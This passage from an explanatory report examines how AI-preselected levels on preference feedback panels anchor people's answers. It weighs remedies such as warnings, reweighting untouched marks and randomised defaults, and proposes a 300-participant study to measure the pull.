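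### Warning people

Warnings take little effort to add, but they don't seem to help much. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts label the topics in improvement plans that school principals had written. The analysts labeled some plans without help, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an explicit warning to be skeptical because of anchoring.

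The analysts agreed with the model's labels 55% of the time without suggestions and 73% of the time with them. Agreement was still 71% with the warning. They worked faster after the warning, at 90 words a minute compared with 71, but the plans with the warning came last, so the analysts may have become quicker with practice.

The study had only six analysts, so it can't establish that warnings have no effect. It also found no significant differences in how often analysts assigned individual topics. But its main result agrees with Lemken's finding that defaults work about as well when people know about them as when they don't.

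A warning may fail because it doesn't tell people what to do. A viewer who knows that the marks can influence her still doesn't know whether "love" has raised her answer by half a step or not at all. If she overcompensates, her answer will be wrong in the other direction. Designers should still tell people where the marks come from, because they have a right to know, but they shouldn't count the notice as a correction for bias.

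### Counting untouched levels differently

The algorithm could also give untouched levels less weight, or ignore them. This requires no extra work from participants and can be done with data that researchers have already collected. It seems sensible because an edit shows that someone responded to the panel, which an untouched level may not show.

However, people override mainly where the model is wrong, so dropping the marks they leave alone discards most of the cases in which the model was right. For example, a careful viewer who loves humor and always picks the funnier film would never edit a humor mark, because every one is already "love". If the software drops these marks and treats a missing quality as zero, as the film panel's algorithm does, it records her strongest taste as indifference.

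Treating the quality as missing would avoid that mistake, but her edits alone would still be misleading. Suppose she would answer "love" on three humor panels and "like" on three others, depending on the films, and all six panels come with "love" marked. Her true average is 0.90, using the values from the normal-curve table. She edits only the three panels where her answer is "like", so her edits average 0.52. This average becomes more misleading as she corrects the panels more accurately.

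Keeping all untouched marks is right for a careful viewer and wrong for one who never reads the panel. A middle course is to ask what an untouched mark usually means. In the earlier example in which 30% of people accepted a "love" mark unread, 44% submitted "love", of whom 20 points truly loved humor, 9 liked it and 15 were indifferent. On the scale where "love" is 2 and "like" is 1, an untouched "love" was therefore worth

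(20 × 2 + 9 × 1 + 15 × 0) ÷ 44 = 1.11

The algorithm could record 1.11 for a pre-selected "love" that the user left untouched and the full 2 for a "love" she selected herself. This is correct on average, but it understates the taste of everyone who read the pre-selected mark and agreed with it. Estimating the percentages also requires a group that sees a blank panel, and the percentages may differ between qualities.

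### Choosing the prior strength and monitoring the pull

Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend choosing the prior strength, μ, for each new topic with a pilot of about 50 people, testing every candidate value on participants whose data played no part in the choice. This matters because the value that predicts best varies widely. In their sample, it ranged from 0.01 for one film panel to 5.0 for one dilemma panel.

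Tuning limits the damage from useless answers, since a prior that makes predictions worse gets a low μ. But it can't identify answers that predict well for the wrong reason, such as marks that people left untouched and that help only by restraining the fit. A pilot of 50 people is too small to measure a modest default effect reliably if each person gives only one answer.

A service that keeps its defaults can monitor their influence by setting a small share of them at random. Suppose 1,000 users each see 60 marks, and the software sets 5% of the marks to levels chosen at random from the five. That gives 3,000 randomised marks, three per user. The slope of the line relating these marks to the submitted answers estimates g, the strength of the pull. If the answers are spread as assumed earlier and the pull varies moderately between people, the margin of error is about 0.03.

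The drawback is that some users will see a level that makes no sense. This may do less harm than designers fear, since Beck and colleagues found that making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how well people checked the next seven. But their participants were checking facts, not reading claims about themselves, so a strange mark on a film panel could be more irritating. Users should know that the software sets some marks at random, although telling them may make them trust all the marks a little less.

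### When a default is worth keeping

The best argument for a default is that an imperfect answer can be better than none. A new user who has made three choices has given the model very little data, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found that panel feedback helped most at this stage. If a blank panel would make her close the app, one or two corrections to a pre-selected level may be the only feedback she gives. The pre-selected level also shows her what the model has inferred.

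This argument is strongest for a personal setting that the user can revise. If a film service wrongly concludes that a user loves suspense, she may get a few bad recommendations and can then change the level. The service should make the setting easy to find and distinguish levels she chose from levels it assumed. Even here the default's influence may last. A viewer who keeps receiving thrillers may come to like them, and a few studies in Lemken's review found default effects that persisted after the default was gone.

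Defaults are much harder to justify when researchers want to know what a population values. A larger sample reduces random error, but not the bias that arises when pre-selected levels shift thousands of answers in the same direction. Nobody is likely to notice this bias, since no individual can check a population average against her own taste. Defaults are also much harder to justify in data for training an AI model that many people will use, and in any test that counts unchanged levels as evidence that the model was right.

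The default is especially likely to distort comparisons between groups, because people differ in how readily they accept suggestions. Beck and colleagues found that participants who were favorable toward AI missed more of its errors, and that those under 35 missed more than older participants. If the same were true of a moral dilemma panel, younger people's answers would stay closer to the model's marks. A researcher could then mistake a difference in how people used the panel for a generational difference in values.

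Measures that encourage reflection may create similar differences between people. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, these measures significantly improved the full answer only among people who enjoy demanding thinking, although people who enjoy it less also became better at finding the right ingredient.

### A study plan for 300 participants

This plan measures how strongly the film panel's defaults influence people and tests two of the more promising alternatives. It keeps the twenty pairs, ten qualities and five levels of the original experiment. The software randomly assigns 300 participants to three groups. Paying each participant the original fee of $3.75 would cost $1,125 before platform charges.

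| Group | People | What the panel shows | Randomised defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's marks | 100 | The model's level on two qualities and a random level on the third | One mark in three, or 20 per person |
| Blank, then reveal | 100 | No levels; after the last panel, the model's level for each of the ten qualities, which participants can use to revise their answers | Three of the ten revealed levels |
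| Neutral start | 100 | "Indifferent" on every quality | None |

For each random mark, the software chooses a quality at random and draws its level from all five with equal probability. This produces 2,000 randomised marks in the first group. If the standard deviation is 1.2 steps for answers and 0.25 for the pull across people, the margin of error for g is about 0.06. That is small enough to distinguish the pull of 0.17 measured for television shows from both zero and the 0.35 measured for jokes.

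The random levels at the end of the blank session show, with a margin of about 0.1, how strong the pull is on people who have already answered. The two estimates come from different screens, so only a large difference between them would suggest that asking first protects people from the pull. Rescaling can correct the averages from the neutral start only if the averages for all ten qualities shrink by the same proportion compared with the blank group, so this is the main thing to check for that design.

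All participants should rate their trust in AI before the session. For every panel, the software should log:

- the pair of films, the choice and the position of the panel in the session
- the level that the model would have marked, the level on the screen and whether chance determined it
- every click with its time, including changes that the participant reversed
- the level that the participant submitted
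- the point at which anyone quit.

The researchers should preregister g in the first group as the main result and report it with its margin of error. They should also report it separately for each quality, for high and low marks, and for people with more and less trust in AI, noting that these estimates are less precise. For each level the model would have marked, they should publish the full distribution of submitted answers beside the distribution from the blank group. They should also report the share of levels that people left untouched, but not as a measure of agreement.

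Researchers should examine the burden on respondents as carefully as they examine bias. They should report the median time and the number of people who quit in each group, counting everyone who started. If 15 people abandon the blank panels and three abandon the marked ones, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, and the researchers should show how the results would change under different assumptions about those who left.

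The study is too small to show which panel predicts choices best. Wojtowicz and colleagues' results imply that the accuracy gain from feedback varied between film participants with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 100 people per group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.3 points, but the five-step film panel's entire gain was 2.6 points. The researchers can still publish the accuracy figures without publishing each predicted choice together with its panel, but a null result would not show that the panels are equally good.

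Anyone who later uses the data also needs to know how the answers were produced. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a template for documenting systems that learn from feedback, including a question about measurement bias. Its example for the film site MovieLens lists anchoring on the displayed predicted rating as a possible bias. Documentation for a feedback panel should likewise list anchoring on the pre-selected level and report the estimated size of its effect. The released data should include the pre-selected level beside every submitted level, so that others can apply a different correction.
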